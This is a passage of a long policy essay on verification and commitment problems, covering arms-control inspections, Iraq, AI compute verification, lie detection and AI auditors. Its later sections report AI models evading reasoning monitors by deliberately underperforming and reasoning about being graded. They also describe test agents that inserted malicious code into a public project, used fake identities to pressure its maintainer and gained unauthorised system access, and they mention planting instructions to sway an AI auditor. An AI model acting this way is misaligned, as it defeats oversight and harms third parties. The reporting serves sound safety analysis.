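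The disclosures also made it harder for Russia to invent a pretext for war. Few people in the West would have believed a staged attack after American officials had described it in advance. Huminski adds that this mattered only if Russia needed a pretext and the West was its main audience. According to Early and Gartzke, the American predictions were sometimes accurate enough to force Russian commanders to adjust their plans. Commercial satellite images let journalists and amateur analysts check official claims about troop movements, but the images did much less to persuade people in China, India and other countries that distrusted Western sources.

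Publishing secrets also makes it harder to collect more of them. Jones points out that each disclosure identifies a person or organisation that the United States is spying on, which helps Russia improve its security. An informant in the Kremlin, unlike a satellite, may be able to reveal an invasion plan only once.

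## Arms-control evidence: what inspection shows and what it exposes

Unlike spy satellites and informants, inspectors need the consent of the country they watch, but they can look inside buildings, count missiles and question engineers. A host that admits them gives up some control over what its rival learns.

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this problem the transparency-security trade-off, in which the access that shows a state is complying may also show an enemy how to attack it. They use it to explain why states spend so much on weapons, about 2.2% of world output in 2016, when rivals could negotiate the same outcome and save the money. They think the usual explanation, that each rival fears the other would cheat in secret, is incomplete, because a state that wanted to prove its compliance could let inspectors go wherever they liked.

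### Two conditions for a deal

In a simplified version of their model, A and B dispute a prize worth 1, and war would destroy 20% of it. B has a 0.4 chance of winning, so war is worth 0.48 to A and 0.32 to B. B could also try to build new weapons in secret, at no cost. If it succeeds, it can get 0.66 of the prize in a settlement. If A notices in time, A attacks.

An agreement not to arm can work only if A is likely enough to detect cheating that B prefers to comply. A's inspectors must also not learn so much that A would rather attack than keep the agreement.

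| What B allows | Chance that A detects arming | Rise in A's chance of winning | Most that A will concede to B | Least that B will accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No inspections | 30% | None | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Visits to declared sites | 75% | 10 points | 0.44 | 0.345 |
| Inspectors anywhere, at any time | 95% | 30 points | 0.28 | 0.32 |

Of the three arrangements, only visits to declared sites make a deal possible. Without inspections, B can expect 0.56 from arming in secret, which is more than A will concede. With inspectors everywhere, A would win a war 90% of the time and could get 0.72 by attacking. B would then get at most 0.28 from a deal and would do better to expel the inspectors and fight at the odds it had before they came. If the declared sites were next to B's command bunkers, so that visiting them also raised A's chance of winning by 30 points, none of the three arrangements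 would allow a deal.

Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections revealed nothing except whether B was arming, some deal would always be possible, even with imperfect monitoring and however tempting it was to cheat. Deals fail because A cannot commit to not exploiting what its inspectors learn. B therefore keeps them out and A remains unsure whether B is arming, so in this model a commitment problem causes the private information.

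The model probably understates the danger to B, because it assumes that A loses its advantage as soon as B shuts the inspectors out. Real inspectors remember what they saw, so before B first lets them in, it has to decide whether it can accept the exposure.

### Battleships, bombers and missiles

Coe and Vaynman looked for the trade-off in three settings: the great powers between the world wars, the superpowers in the Cold War, and Iraq after 1991. The arms races in these settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. That share reflects how much was at stake, but not how much of the spending the trade-off caused.

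The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s had no provision for inspections and didn't need any. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could keep count. Aircraft were harder to monitor because a factory that made airliners could soon switch to bombers. Inspectors could have checked such factories, as Allied supervisors had done in Germany after the First World War, but Britain refused to admit any. Its stocks of war material were dangerously low, and the minister in charge of the navy worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised to defend France against Germany, and the government feared that France would stop believing this promise if it saw how low the stocks were. Openness about capabilities might therefore have weakened an alliance that was helping to keep the peace.

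During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that each could count by satellite. The main exception in Coe and Vaynman's account is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned missiles small enough to move by truck at night. The United States at first proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, but then realised that it could not accept such inspections itself, because Soviet inspectors would be able to study American stealth technology and radar.

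American negotiators later asked for access to only one missile factory. They also devised a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type, without revealing technical details of the permitted missiles. Soviet leaders changed their minds too, after concluding that their generals were mainly trying to hide waste and incompetence. The United States knew that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but expected to catch enough.

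Such inspections have since become harder to negotiate. The New START treaty, which limited American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*. Russia had already suspended its participation, and it opposes intrusive inspections. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors* proposes verifying future limits with satellites and other remote sensing instead.

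### Iraq and the inspectors

After the Gulf War of 1991, the United Nations required Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and its longer-range missiles. Economic sanctions would stay in place until inspectors confirmed that it had done so. Iraq secretly destroyed most of the weapons it had not declared, along with records that could have proved their destruction. The United States invaded in 2003, partly because it believed Iraq was still hiding such weapons, but Iraq no longer had any.

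Coe and Vaynman attribute the failure of inspections to the trade-off. The United States could not monitor Iraq well from outside. It learned about much of the biological weapons programme only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamil, defected in 1995. Inspectors therefore needed access to any place that might hide weapons, including Saddam's palaces and the offices of the organisation that concealed the weapons programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the organisation also protected him from assassination.

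Saddam had good reason to worry, because the United States was trying to have him overthrown. The CIA infiltrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people planning a coup. In recorded meetings, Saddam's officials discussed whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites connected with Saddam's security.

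Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq had weapons to hide. Unravelling depends on this inference, but here it was wrong because Iraq had another reason to keep inspectors out.

Debs and Monteiro argued that inspections could never have proved that Iraq had no weapons programme. Coe and Vaynman reply that enough inspectors could have watched every possible site, and that an American-led team searched the country after the invasion at modest cost. Because the regime had already fallen by then, the search shows that thorough inspection was technically possible, but not that Saddam could safely have allowed it.

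Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, gives a different explanation, also based partly on Saddam's recorded meetings. A government will give in to a threat only if it believes that doing so will end the punishment. Pauly's chapter on Iraq, *Sanctions with Inspectors*, traces how Saddam lost this belief. In August 1991 he complained to his advisers that he had given up all his weapons and the Americans had not given him even a piece of bread in return. In 1993 Iraq accepted long-term monitoring, but the sanctions stayed in place.

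For several years Iraq admitted only what it thought the inspectors already knew, because it expected any new admission to bring more punishment. After Kamil defected, Iraq left boxes of documents on his chicken farm and hinted that inspectors should look there. The CIA later concluded that Iraq's major concealment efforts ended in 1995. But at the time, the documents convinced Western governments that Iraq was very good at deception, and the inspectors asked to see more military sites and palaces.

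In 1997 the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. Saddam told his advisers that Iraq could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". Iraq stopped cooperating with inspectors in August 1998.

The explanations partly overlap, since Pauly accepts that demands that threatened the regime mattered in the later 1990s, especially after 1998. Saddam's fear for his safety better explains which sites Iraq closed to inspectors, but not why it stopped cooperating altogether, which fits better with his doubts that sanctions would be lifted. The two explanations imply different remedies. Inspectors who could not leak secrets would have removed the danger that Coe and Vaynman describe, but Iraq would still have had little to gain from admitting them if sanctions were permanent.

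Greater openness about American intentions would not have helped in either case. Iraq's leaders knew from public statements that the United States wanted Saddam gone, which was one reason they refused to cooperate.

Intercepted messages did not reliably reveal Iraq's intentions either. In February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN about an Iraqi officer's order to remove mentions of nerve agents, which he took as proof of obstruction. According to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Details Hussein's Pre-Invasion Efforts*, a later Pentagon report found that Powell had misread an attempt to comply.

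### Why some technologies are easier to inspect

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) compared 24 military technologies by how easily an observer can distinguish their military uses from their civilian ones, and by how deeply they are embedded in the armed forces and the economy. If the uses are hard to distinguish, inspectors need to look more closely. If the technology is also used almost everywhere, they will see many things that have nothing to do with the treaty.

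| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles since about 1970. States have agreed limits with various kinds of monitoring. | Warships, aircraft and tanks. States rely on their own intelligence or restrict what inspectors may see. |
| **Military use hard to distinguish** | Nuclear technology. States have accepted intrusive inspections. | Cyber weapons, drones and modern satellites. States have agreed almost no limits. |

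Nuclear power plants and bomb programmes can use the same fuel facilities, so only inspectors can tell them apart. But inspecting a nuclear plant reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In the 1960s, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets. They also saw that inspections would show the Soviet Union that West Germany was not building a bomb, which gave the Soviets less reason to attack. This is a fairly clear case of transparency about capabilities removing a motive for preventive war.

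Satellites are much harder to inspect. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to include the American Space Shuttle, and the United States could not find an acceptable way to prove that the Shuttle was harmless. Three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 failed.

A technology can move along these scales. In 1964 American satellites could already photograph Soviet rocket sites, but military and civilian rockets used similar launch pads, and talks on freezing missile numbers failed. A few years later the military rockets were in underground silos. Vaynman and Volpe think this move did more than better satellites to make the missile treaties of the 1970s possible. Coe and Vaynman give more of the credit to the satellites. If the move to silos mattered, governments can make their weapons easier to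 verify by choosing where to put them.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the worst category for arms control, with cyber weapons. Military and civilian AI systems may differ only in their code, and both armies and companies will use AI for almost everything. They suggest that states should make agreements about how they use AI rather than which systems they build. Their data exclude components such as microprocessors, so the data don't test whether a treaty could limit AI chips.

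Computing hardware is easier to find than software, because a large data centre needs thousands of specialised chips, a lot of electricity and a cooling system. But the same chips can run a customer service chatbot, design a weapon or train a banned model, so a limit on the amount of computation is easier to verify than a limit on its purpose. Inspections could also expose secrets, since one data centre may already serve companies, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. Harack and colleagues advise governments to build AI facilities away from sensitive military equipment to make later inspections less dangerous.

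### What AI verification could check

Harack and colleagues considered what states could verify in 2025 and what they might be able to verify after five years of serious effort. They deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, for example that developers could spread a large training run over many small data centres and that armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work.

| Type of agreement | Verifiable in 2025? | After five years of serious effort? |
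|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a shared project | Yes | Yes |
| Give AI chips to another state | Yes, if the giver tolerates the risk of misuse | Yes, if the giver tolerates the risk of misuse |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computations in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | To a very limited extent | To a limited extent |

To regulate computations without exposing them, they propose a system that would work roughly as follows:

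1. Trusted hardware in a data centre makes a short digital fingerprint of the data, code and settings used in each computation. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the contents, but it would not match if someone later altered them.
2. The inspecting state receives the fingerprints.
3. The operator sends the original material to a neutral data centre that both states have built and guard together. Computers there confirm that it matches the fingerprints.
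4. The same computers test whether the computation followed the agreed rules, and release only the result.

An inspector could check whether a declared training run stayed below an agreed size without seeing the model or its data. Checking a random sample would often be enough. If 300 randomly chosen computations all pass, the inspector can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all computations break the rules. But 1% of a large country's computing power could still be a lot, and the sample includes only computations that the hardware recorded.

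There are two main ways to make the fingerprints. The first is confidential computing, which lets a computer process data without showing it to the operator. Some leading AI chips already support it. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a commercial Microsoft service that uses it, as well as similar efforts at OpenAI and Anthropic. The second is to put separate devices on the network cables. Harack and colleagues think developers could design and install such devices in as little as several months, whereas adding new features to the chips would take several years. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record everything entering and leaving a group of AI chips.

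That device would not reveal chips that a state had never declared. Inspectors would have to look for those in other ways, such as comparing sales records with chip inventories or watching for unexplained electricity use. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) examines how much secret work a data centre could hide from someone who measures its power use. The same amount of computation can use different amounts of energy, so measurements alone leave some room for cheating. Inspectors could reduce that room by repeating the declared work on their own hardware.

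Other parts of the plan also need work. Harack and colleagues say researchers still need to find out whether confidential computing can withstand the most sophisticated attacks, and how to build a neutral data centre that keeps secrets from everyone. The cost of fingerprinting network traffic on a large scale is unknown. Proving that a finished chip contains no hidden features may require destroying it.

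Weapons are likely to remain the hardest case. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) argues that international limits on AI in nuclear forces are unlikely because they would be very hard to verify, even with highly intrusive inspections.

### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley (2026) warns in *Proving the Negative* that progress in verification could make an AI agreement less likely. He considers a treaty under which the United States and China would have to declare in advance any training run above a certain size. AI could help inspectors find undeclared runs, but it could also help them extract secrets from apparently harmless records. A series of simple compliance reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. Records of broken chips might show how reliable a country's computing systems are. A state also has to consider what future AI systems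 could infer from data it hands over today.

Daley expects a vicious circle. A state that fears spying provides less data, which leaves its rival less sure that it is complying. Opponents of the treaty point to this uncertainty and demand stricter checks. These would expose more secrets, making the first state even more reluctant to share data.

In the 1963 talks on banning nuclear tests, negotiators discussed sending inspectors to suspicious sites because seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. Each government based its number on how much uncertainty it could tolerate, not on a technical calculation. Inspections also created opportunities for spying. The treaty the two governments signed that year did not ban underground tests, the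 only ones that required intrusive inspections.

The gap between three and seven was not the only obstacle, because the two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording. Uncertainty about underground tests decreased as scientists from several countries spent two decades developing monitoring methods that later became part of a comprehensive test-ban treaty. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) describes the network of about 300 sensor stations that now helps detect tests. Better monitoring eventually made a stronger agreement possible in that case, though Daley doubts that AI negotiators will have 20 years.

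The earlier example shows when his warning would apply. Suppose AI raises the chance of detecting cheating during visits to declared sites from 75% to 90%, but also helps A learn enough to raise its chance of winning by 28 points instead of 10. The deal then fails, because A could get more than 0.70 by attacking. But if B can control what A receives, it could use the better technology to reveal less. If A could still detect 75% of cheating from records that raised its chance of winning by only 5 points, there would be slightly more room for agreement than before.

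Supporters of privacy-preserving methods think zero-knowledge proofs, which reveal nothing except that a statement is true, could in principle replace the records that Daley worries about. The sensor at the Soviet missile factory did something similar with much simpler technology. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* argues that users of commercial AI services should be able to inspect everything a provider discloses about them. Daley wants a similar safeguard for governments under inspection, so that they could verify what inspectors had collected, kept and passed on.

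These methods have limits. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) discusses claims that depend on an outside judgement or measurement, such as whether an AI-designed drug works in a laboratory test. Earlier research has found limits on how quickly anyone can verify computations of this kind, even without keeping them private. Counting the operations in a training run does not require such a judgement, but deciding whether the resulting model is dangerous might. Daley adds that a proof controls only what the proof itself reveals. Intelligence agencies can still combine its result with satellite images, electricity use and job advertisements. Governments must also decide how much remaining risk to accept, which a proof cannot settle.

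A trusted intermediary, whether human or AI, could also keep inspection data secret, but both sides would have to believe it was impartial and secure. The UN inspectors in Iraq were supposed to be independent, but the CIA infiltrated them.

### Conduct, capability and intention

Even perfect verification of this kind would show only what a state has and has done. A data centre's records can show that a training run stayed below a limit, but not what the government plans to do with the model or whether it will still respect the limit next year. Iraq had no banned weapons in its last years under Saddam, but Coe and Vaynman say it planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended. An inspector could have confirmed that the weapons were gone without finding any trace of that plan.

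Coe and Vaynman argue that a treaty need not depend on good intentions. As with the visible arming discussed earlier, a state that wants to cheat will hold back if its rival would notice and respond in time. Battleships left rivals plenty of time to do so, but Daley points out that a developer can copy an AI model as soon as it is trained. An inspector who discovers a banned training run after it has finished may therefore be too late to stop anyone from using the model.

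## Technical evidence: whether the intentions of leaders and AI systems can be read

An inspector who finds no banned weapons still doesn't know whether the government plans to build some later. One way to find out would be to question its leaders with an AI lie detector, and another would be to let an AI that both sides trust read the government's files. As governments hand decisions to AI systems, a rival may also be able to examine those systems instead of the people who own them.

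### Lie detection for leaders

Before a treaty took effect, each leader might answer questions such as "Do you intend to keep this agreement?" while an AI system analysed the leader's words, voice, face or brain activity. The other government would see the result. In Fearon's model, a promise carries no information if a leader who planned to cheat would make the same promise. A reliable lie detector would make the promise informative, because only a sincere leader could pass.

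People are bad at spotting lies, and even professionals who judge credibility often do no better than chance. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, combined the results of 3,653 computer models that classify written or transcribed statements as truthful or deceptive. The models were right 74.4% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. People trained to score statements by hand, for example by the amount of detail, reach about 70%.

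Large language models did about one percentage point worse at detecting lies than simpler statistical methods, perhaps because researchers mostly prompted them instead of training them for the task. Loconte and colleagues searched for studies in March 2025, so their figures don't cover the much more capable models released since. But lie detection had improved little over the previous 25 years despite better software, and they think poor data is a bigger obstacle than weak models.

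One lie-detection model's accuracy fell by almost five points when researchers tested it on a different dataset from the one it was trained on. Accuracy can fall more when the subject of the lies changes. Some models that could recognise lies about opinions did no better than chance on lies about intentions, which a treaty test would have to detect. Some signs of lying in one language don't apply in another, and 82% of the studies used English.

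About 42% of the studies dealt with fake reviews. The most widely used collection took its genuine reviews from TripAdvisor and paid online workers to write the fake ones, so a model could score well by recognising where a review came from. Models seem to do fairly well on real-life material, such as court testimony, but researchers often have to guess who was lying. Only 12% of the studies used statements that someone could fully check. Examples from heads of state would be even harder to collect, because historians rarely know what a leader privately intended when signing a treaty, and a leader who breaks a promise may have meant it at the time.

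Tests that use voice and video give less reason for confidence. Mammoth Times (2025) describes a Michigan State University study in which AI systems judged whether people in recordings were lying, in 12 experiments with over 19,000 simulated judges. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Can AI detect when a person is lying*, the AI called almost everyone a liar in some set-ups and almost everyone honest in others. MIT Technology Review found the psychology behind commercial AI lie detectors even flimsier than the research behind the polygraph, though the detectors were already in use at borders and in job interviews.

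### What a 75% accurate test would do

Suppose a government thinks there is a 15% chance that a rival leader plans to break a treaty. It would attack if it put that chance above 25%, roughly the threshold in the earlier example of a state inspecting a rival that may be rising. Without a test of the leader's intentions, it stays at peace.

Suppose a lie detector gives the right answer for 75% of liars and 75% of sincere leaders. Of 400 leaders in this position, 60 would be planning to cheat. The test would flag 45 of them, along with 85 of the 340 sincere leaders. A leader who failed would have a 35% chance of being a liar, which is enough to provoke an attack. The test would raise the risk of war from zero to about 33%, and roughly two thirds of the attacks would be on leaders who meant to keep their word.

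The same test can also prevent war. A government whose suspicion started at 30% would attack if there were no test. A pass would lower the suspicion to 12.5%, which is low enough to avert the attack. The test would therefore cut the risk of war from 100% to 40%, the chance that the leader fails it.

A much better detector would not remove the danger. At 95% accuracy and a starting suspicion of 15%, the risk of war would still be about 19%, and almost a quarter of the attacks would be mistakes. Repeating the test would help only if the errors were independent, but a nervous leader might fail every time.

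Existing models perform poorly on unbalanced datasets. Where nine in ten statements were of the same kind, Loconte and colleagues estimate that models were right about 84% of the time, less than the 90% they would have scored by always giving the more common answer.

### Who would have to take the test

A treaty usually depends on more than one person. If it needs the support of the president, the defence minister and three generals to survive, a rival might want to test all five. Even if all five were sincere, a 75% accurate test would clear all of them only 24% of the time, assuming its errors were independent. Testing the president alone would produce fewer false alarms but miss a general who was planning to cheat.

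A government could also send people who do not know its secrets. A foreign minister who had never heard of a secret weapons programme could truthfully deny it and pass even a perfect test. The rival would have to work out who was likely to know, and a government that expected such tests would have a reason to tell fewer people. Today's leaders also cannot speak for their successors, who may inherit a treaty they never wanted.

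Leaders would also have to consent. A president who agreed to answer questions about a treaty might also be asked how many casualties the country would accept to defend an ally. An honest answer would reveal the country's resolve, and in the earlier bargaining examples, a state that reveals its reluctance to fight gets worse terms. Even leaders who meant to keep the treaty would therefore have good reason to refuse, so a refusal would be weak evidence that a leader meant to break it. Leaders who agreed could practise against a copy of the detector until they passed.

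### An AI that reads both sides' files

Orders, budgets and internal messages may reveal more about a government's plans than its leader's answers do, but no government will hand them to a rival. Forethought sketches an arrangement in which two organisations jointly hire an AI auditor and agree on the questions it will answer. One of them gives the auditor its data, and the auditor asks for anything important that seems to be missing. Both then receive a report that answers the agreed questions and states how confident the auditor is that it had proper access and that nobody tried to mislead it. The auditor's servers then delete the data.

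Two governments could each undergo such an audit. The auditor might report, for example, whether anyone had ordered preparations for a training run above the agreed limit, without revealing where the country's data centres were.

Forethought also describes an AI mediator that would hear each side's private wishes and look for a deal both would accept. This is less helpful for revealing hidden resolve, because the mediator may have only a government's word for how much it would endure, whereas an auditor can compare a claim with the files. Forethought accepts that the parties will sometimes gain by misleading the mediator, and that no design can fully prevent this without giving up many good deals.

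Before either government relied on an auditor, it would need good answers to several questions about the auditor itself:

- Is the computer running the model that both governments agreed on?
- Does the model favour one government, or the company that trained it?
- Can it keep data or send any out through a hidden channel?
- Are the files it sees genuine and complete? A government could use its own AI to fabricate years of consistent emails.
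- Could someone change its conclusions by planting instructions in the files?

The cryptographic methods described in Lawfare could show that the agreed program produced the stated result, but not that the people who wrote the files were telling the truth. Forethought suggests building prototypes that try to detect whether they are in a real environment or a fake one. It also suggests studying how to show two parties exactly what code is running on a computer in the same room.

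The auditor's report could itself leak secrets. Ten yes-or-no answers can carry very little information, but 43 are enough to identify any ten-metre square on Earth, such as the site of a missile silo. A page of ordinary prose could hide far more. Both sides could limit the auditor to a few fixed answers, but it would then have trouble explaining its doubts about the evidence.

Bias is harder to rule out. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that people with opposing interests could each train an AI to make accurate predictions, then use tools that examine its internal workings to extract what it represents as true. If the rival systems kept giving the same answers, people would have reason to trust them. Shulman says such systems could help people assess other states' intentions, among other subjects. But agreement is weaker evidence if the systems learned from the same data or share an undetected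 flaw, and a country without technical expertise would still have to trust someone else's check.

Forethought says that the security needed for high-stakes negotiation isn't possible today, and suggests starting with legal and financial audits. Even a perfect auditor could miss a plan that nobody had written down. Such an auditor might have found the notes Hitler's adjutant took at the November 1937 meeting, but a leader who expected an audit could forbid notes.

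### What an inspector can see inside an AI system

In some ways, an AI system should be easier to read than a leader. An inspector with full access can copy it, ask it the same question thousands of times and record every number it computes. The programs in the theory of program games could also be inspected, and were short enough for another program to prove what they would do. Nobody can yet prove anything comparable about a leading AI model, whose behaviour depends on a vast set of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts automatically.

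In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) compare inspecting AI systems with inspecting missiles under the INF Treaty. Two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, looked the same from outside, but the treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors could distinguish them by measuring the neutrons from their warheads, and experts on both sides could check the measurement. Fujimoto and Benz find no equivalent for AI. Researchers can trace some of what happens inside a model, but their methods do not yet produce conclusive evidence that experts generally accept.

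One promising approach is a lie detector that examines a model's internal activity. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an example in which an inspector waits until the model finishes a task, then asks whether it answered in the way it thinks a fully informed user would want. The inspector fills in the answer "yes" for the model and checks whether its internal activity indicates that this answer is a lie. The paper leaves open whether detectors that judge words the model did not choose are practical.

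Researchers can instruct an AI model to lie and collect as many examples as they want, which they can't do with heads of state. A detector trained on those examples may still fail on lies that the model tells without being instructed to. Newer designs could also make lies harder to detect. According to Forkast, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, uses a technique called recurrent depth that makes its internal traces much less legible than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

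An inspector also has to know that the model in use is the one that passed. *Demonstrating Restraint* points out that anyone with a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. A model that reliably refused to help attack other countries might still help build a successor that would not. A rival would therefore have to check later models too, and watch for computing power that could run undeclared ones.

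### Written reasoning and tests

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers use other AI systems to monitor this text for problems. This monitoring is the closest developers can get to reading a model's plans, but it is becoming less reliable. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI found monitors were substantially less able to follow that model's reasoning. In tests designed to make it evade monitors, the model sometimes escaped detection by deliberately underperforming. It also scored 60.9% on one measure of a model's ability to control its written reasoning, up from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Forkast.

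OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It saw no sign of reasoning hidden in ordinary-looking text, and it found the model less likely overall than its predecessor to break safety rules. This gives OpenAI some reassurance, but it would reassure a rival government much less, because a state that wanted to hide its AI's purpose could also tell it to evade monitoring.

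Another weakness of monitors that see only a model's outputs is that they need a trusted AI at least as capable as the one they are checking, as *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* notes. A country that had fallen behind might not have one, and in the theory of preventive war, the declining side most needs reassurance.

Behavioural tests do not require understanding how a model works, but they can miss rare failures. A model that would launch an unauthorised attack in one real situation in 10,000 has about a 90% chance of passing 1,000 realistic tests. More tests would solve this if the model behaved the same in tests as in real use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) discusses models that reason about how they will be graded, and warns that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. It advises reading the test results alongside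 its findings on the model's awareness of being evaluated.

In program games, a simulated opponent receives the same input as a real one, so it cannot behave well only when it is being checked. An inspector of AI models would have to make tests equally hard to distinguish from real use, which becomes more difficult as models get better at detecting small inconsistencies.

### Attacks that nobody ordered

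In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, accidentally let models take hostile action against real targets. The institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 122 attempts at two hacking exercises, according to its technical report (quoted in Willison, 2026). *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that agents tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to press its maintainer to accept it. The institute had turned off the models' safety filters, and it found no evidence of real harm.

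Questioning a model beforehand might not reveal such a danger. Suppose an inspector asked whether attacking a stranger's software project would be harmful, and the model said yes. The model could answer honestly in conversation and still fail to apply that judgment while pursuing a goal. Even a perfect lie detector would then detect no lie, and an inspector who relied on it would misjudge how the model would act.

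Repeating the exercise with a newer model might not settle the matter. If the newer model attacked less often but said more often that it was being tested, it might have become safer or might have behaved better because it suspected a test. Better internal lie detectors might eventually help distinguish these explanations.

Complete records don't guarantee that anyone will notice a problem either. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases of its models gaining unauthorised access to real systems during cyber tests, and disclosed three in July. In August, while preparing material for METR, an outside evaluator, it found transcripts that the search had overlooked, which contained a fourth case from January. A foreign inspector would lack Anthropic's full access and might face a developer that wanted to hide something.

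### War between AIs and people

Unreadable AI systems could also become parties to a war. Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies Fearon's model to a conflict between people and AIs that have different goals, can reason strategically and have roughly human-level power. He argues that the two sides would be unusually likely to disagree about who would win.

An AI's score on a multiple-choice test is hard to convert into its chance of winning a war. There would be no earlier wars between AIs and people to learn from, and some familiar weapons, such as biological ones, might have no effect on machines. Training also produces strategies that nobody designed, and AIs can behave unexpectedly in new situations.

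Uncertainty alone need not prevent a settlement, because both sides might be equally uncertain and reach the same estimate. Goldstein replies that AIs and people may analyse evidence very differently, and he expects many people to be overconfident because they think of AI as a tool that could never fight them. Bluffing may also work better than usual when nobody has a good idea of what an AI can do.

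For example, if people thought they had a 90% chance of winning and the AIs put their own chance at 50%, a division could satisfy both only if war would destroy at least 29% of what they would be fighting over.

People may understand AIs less well than AIs understand people, which Goldstein's comparison of two unfamiliar opponents tends to obscure. AIs learn from an enormous amount of human writing about war and politics, while people struggle to understand how AIs reach their decisions. An AI that can deliberately underperform in a test can also hide its strength. People would then be like the state that makes an offer to an opponent of unknown strength, and might risk offering too little.

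Goldstein recommends measuring AI capabilities better and building AI systems that analyse information in ways similar to people. The second proposal could prevent some wars even if both sides' estimates were wrong. If people and AIs used the same flawed method and both concluded that people had a 70% chance of winning, they could still reach a deal even though the true chance was 50%. The deal would be at risk if the AIs discovered the error first.

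## Policy analyses: making restraint binding in a race for advanced AI

Governments competing to build advanced AI may face an extreme form of the commitment problem. Much of the policy debate concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at most intellectual work, and superintelligence, which would far surpass them. A country that built such a system well before the others might gain a decisive strategic advantage. Nobody could then punish it for breaking its earlier promises, so those promises would be worth little.

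### The case for a preventive attack

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines a 2025 argument by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. They predict that great powers will use cyberattacks, or even missile strikes on data centres, to sabotage any rival that tries to build superintelligence first. They call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war.

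Delaney treats the United States as the leader and China as the possible attacker. He splits the argument into three claims and estimates how likely each is if the ones before it are true:

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70%).
- China responds with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (about 60%).
- The United States backs down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

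Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 25% chance that the whole argument holds. The same estimates imply a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down. The estimates are one researcher's judgements, and the claims are not fully independent, since, as Delaney notes, China is less likely to attack if it expects fierce retaliation.

The second claim depends on whether China could trust an American promise of restraint. Delaney finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could say or do before gaining its advantage that would bind it afterwards, since ordinary international pressure would no longer work. He allows that the United States might choose not to use its advantage, because subduing China could divert resources from rapid economic growth, end profitable trade and expose American cities to any nuclear weapons that survived. But China would then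 be relying on American self-interest, which could change if these drawbacks shrank.

China might also fear that a superintelligence would escape American control and threaten both countries. Unlike a promise, proof that the United States fully controlled its AI would ease this fear, but it would also show that the United States could use the AI against China.

### Why the attack may never come

Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* sets out the conditions that make preventive war more or less likely. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to attack to keep its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. If so, a country that is catching up may have good reason to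 hide its progress.

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) offers several competing views of the danger. Fearon, one of the contributors, argues that AGI will not undo nuclear deterrence. To escape retaliation, a country would have to destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once or build a nearly perfect defence. A disarming strike would require thousands of steps to go right the first time, with no realistic way to test the plan. The rival could also respond with decoys, more isolated command systems or weapons smuggled into the attacker's country in advance.

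Fearon points out that North Korea's nuclear weapons make invading it very dangerous, even though its economy is minuscule compared with those of the United States, China or South Korea. He compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war, so a weaker state can win if it cares more about the outcome. If he is right, even a large lead in AI would shift power between nuclear states much less than Hendrycks and his co-authors fear, and the leader could not simply dictate terms. States without nuclear weapons would not have this protection.

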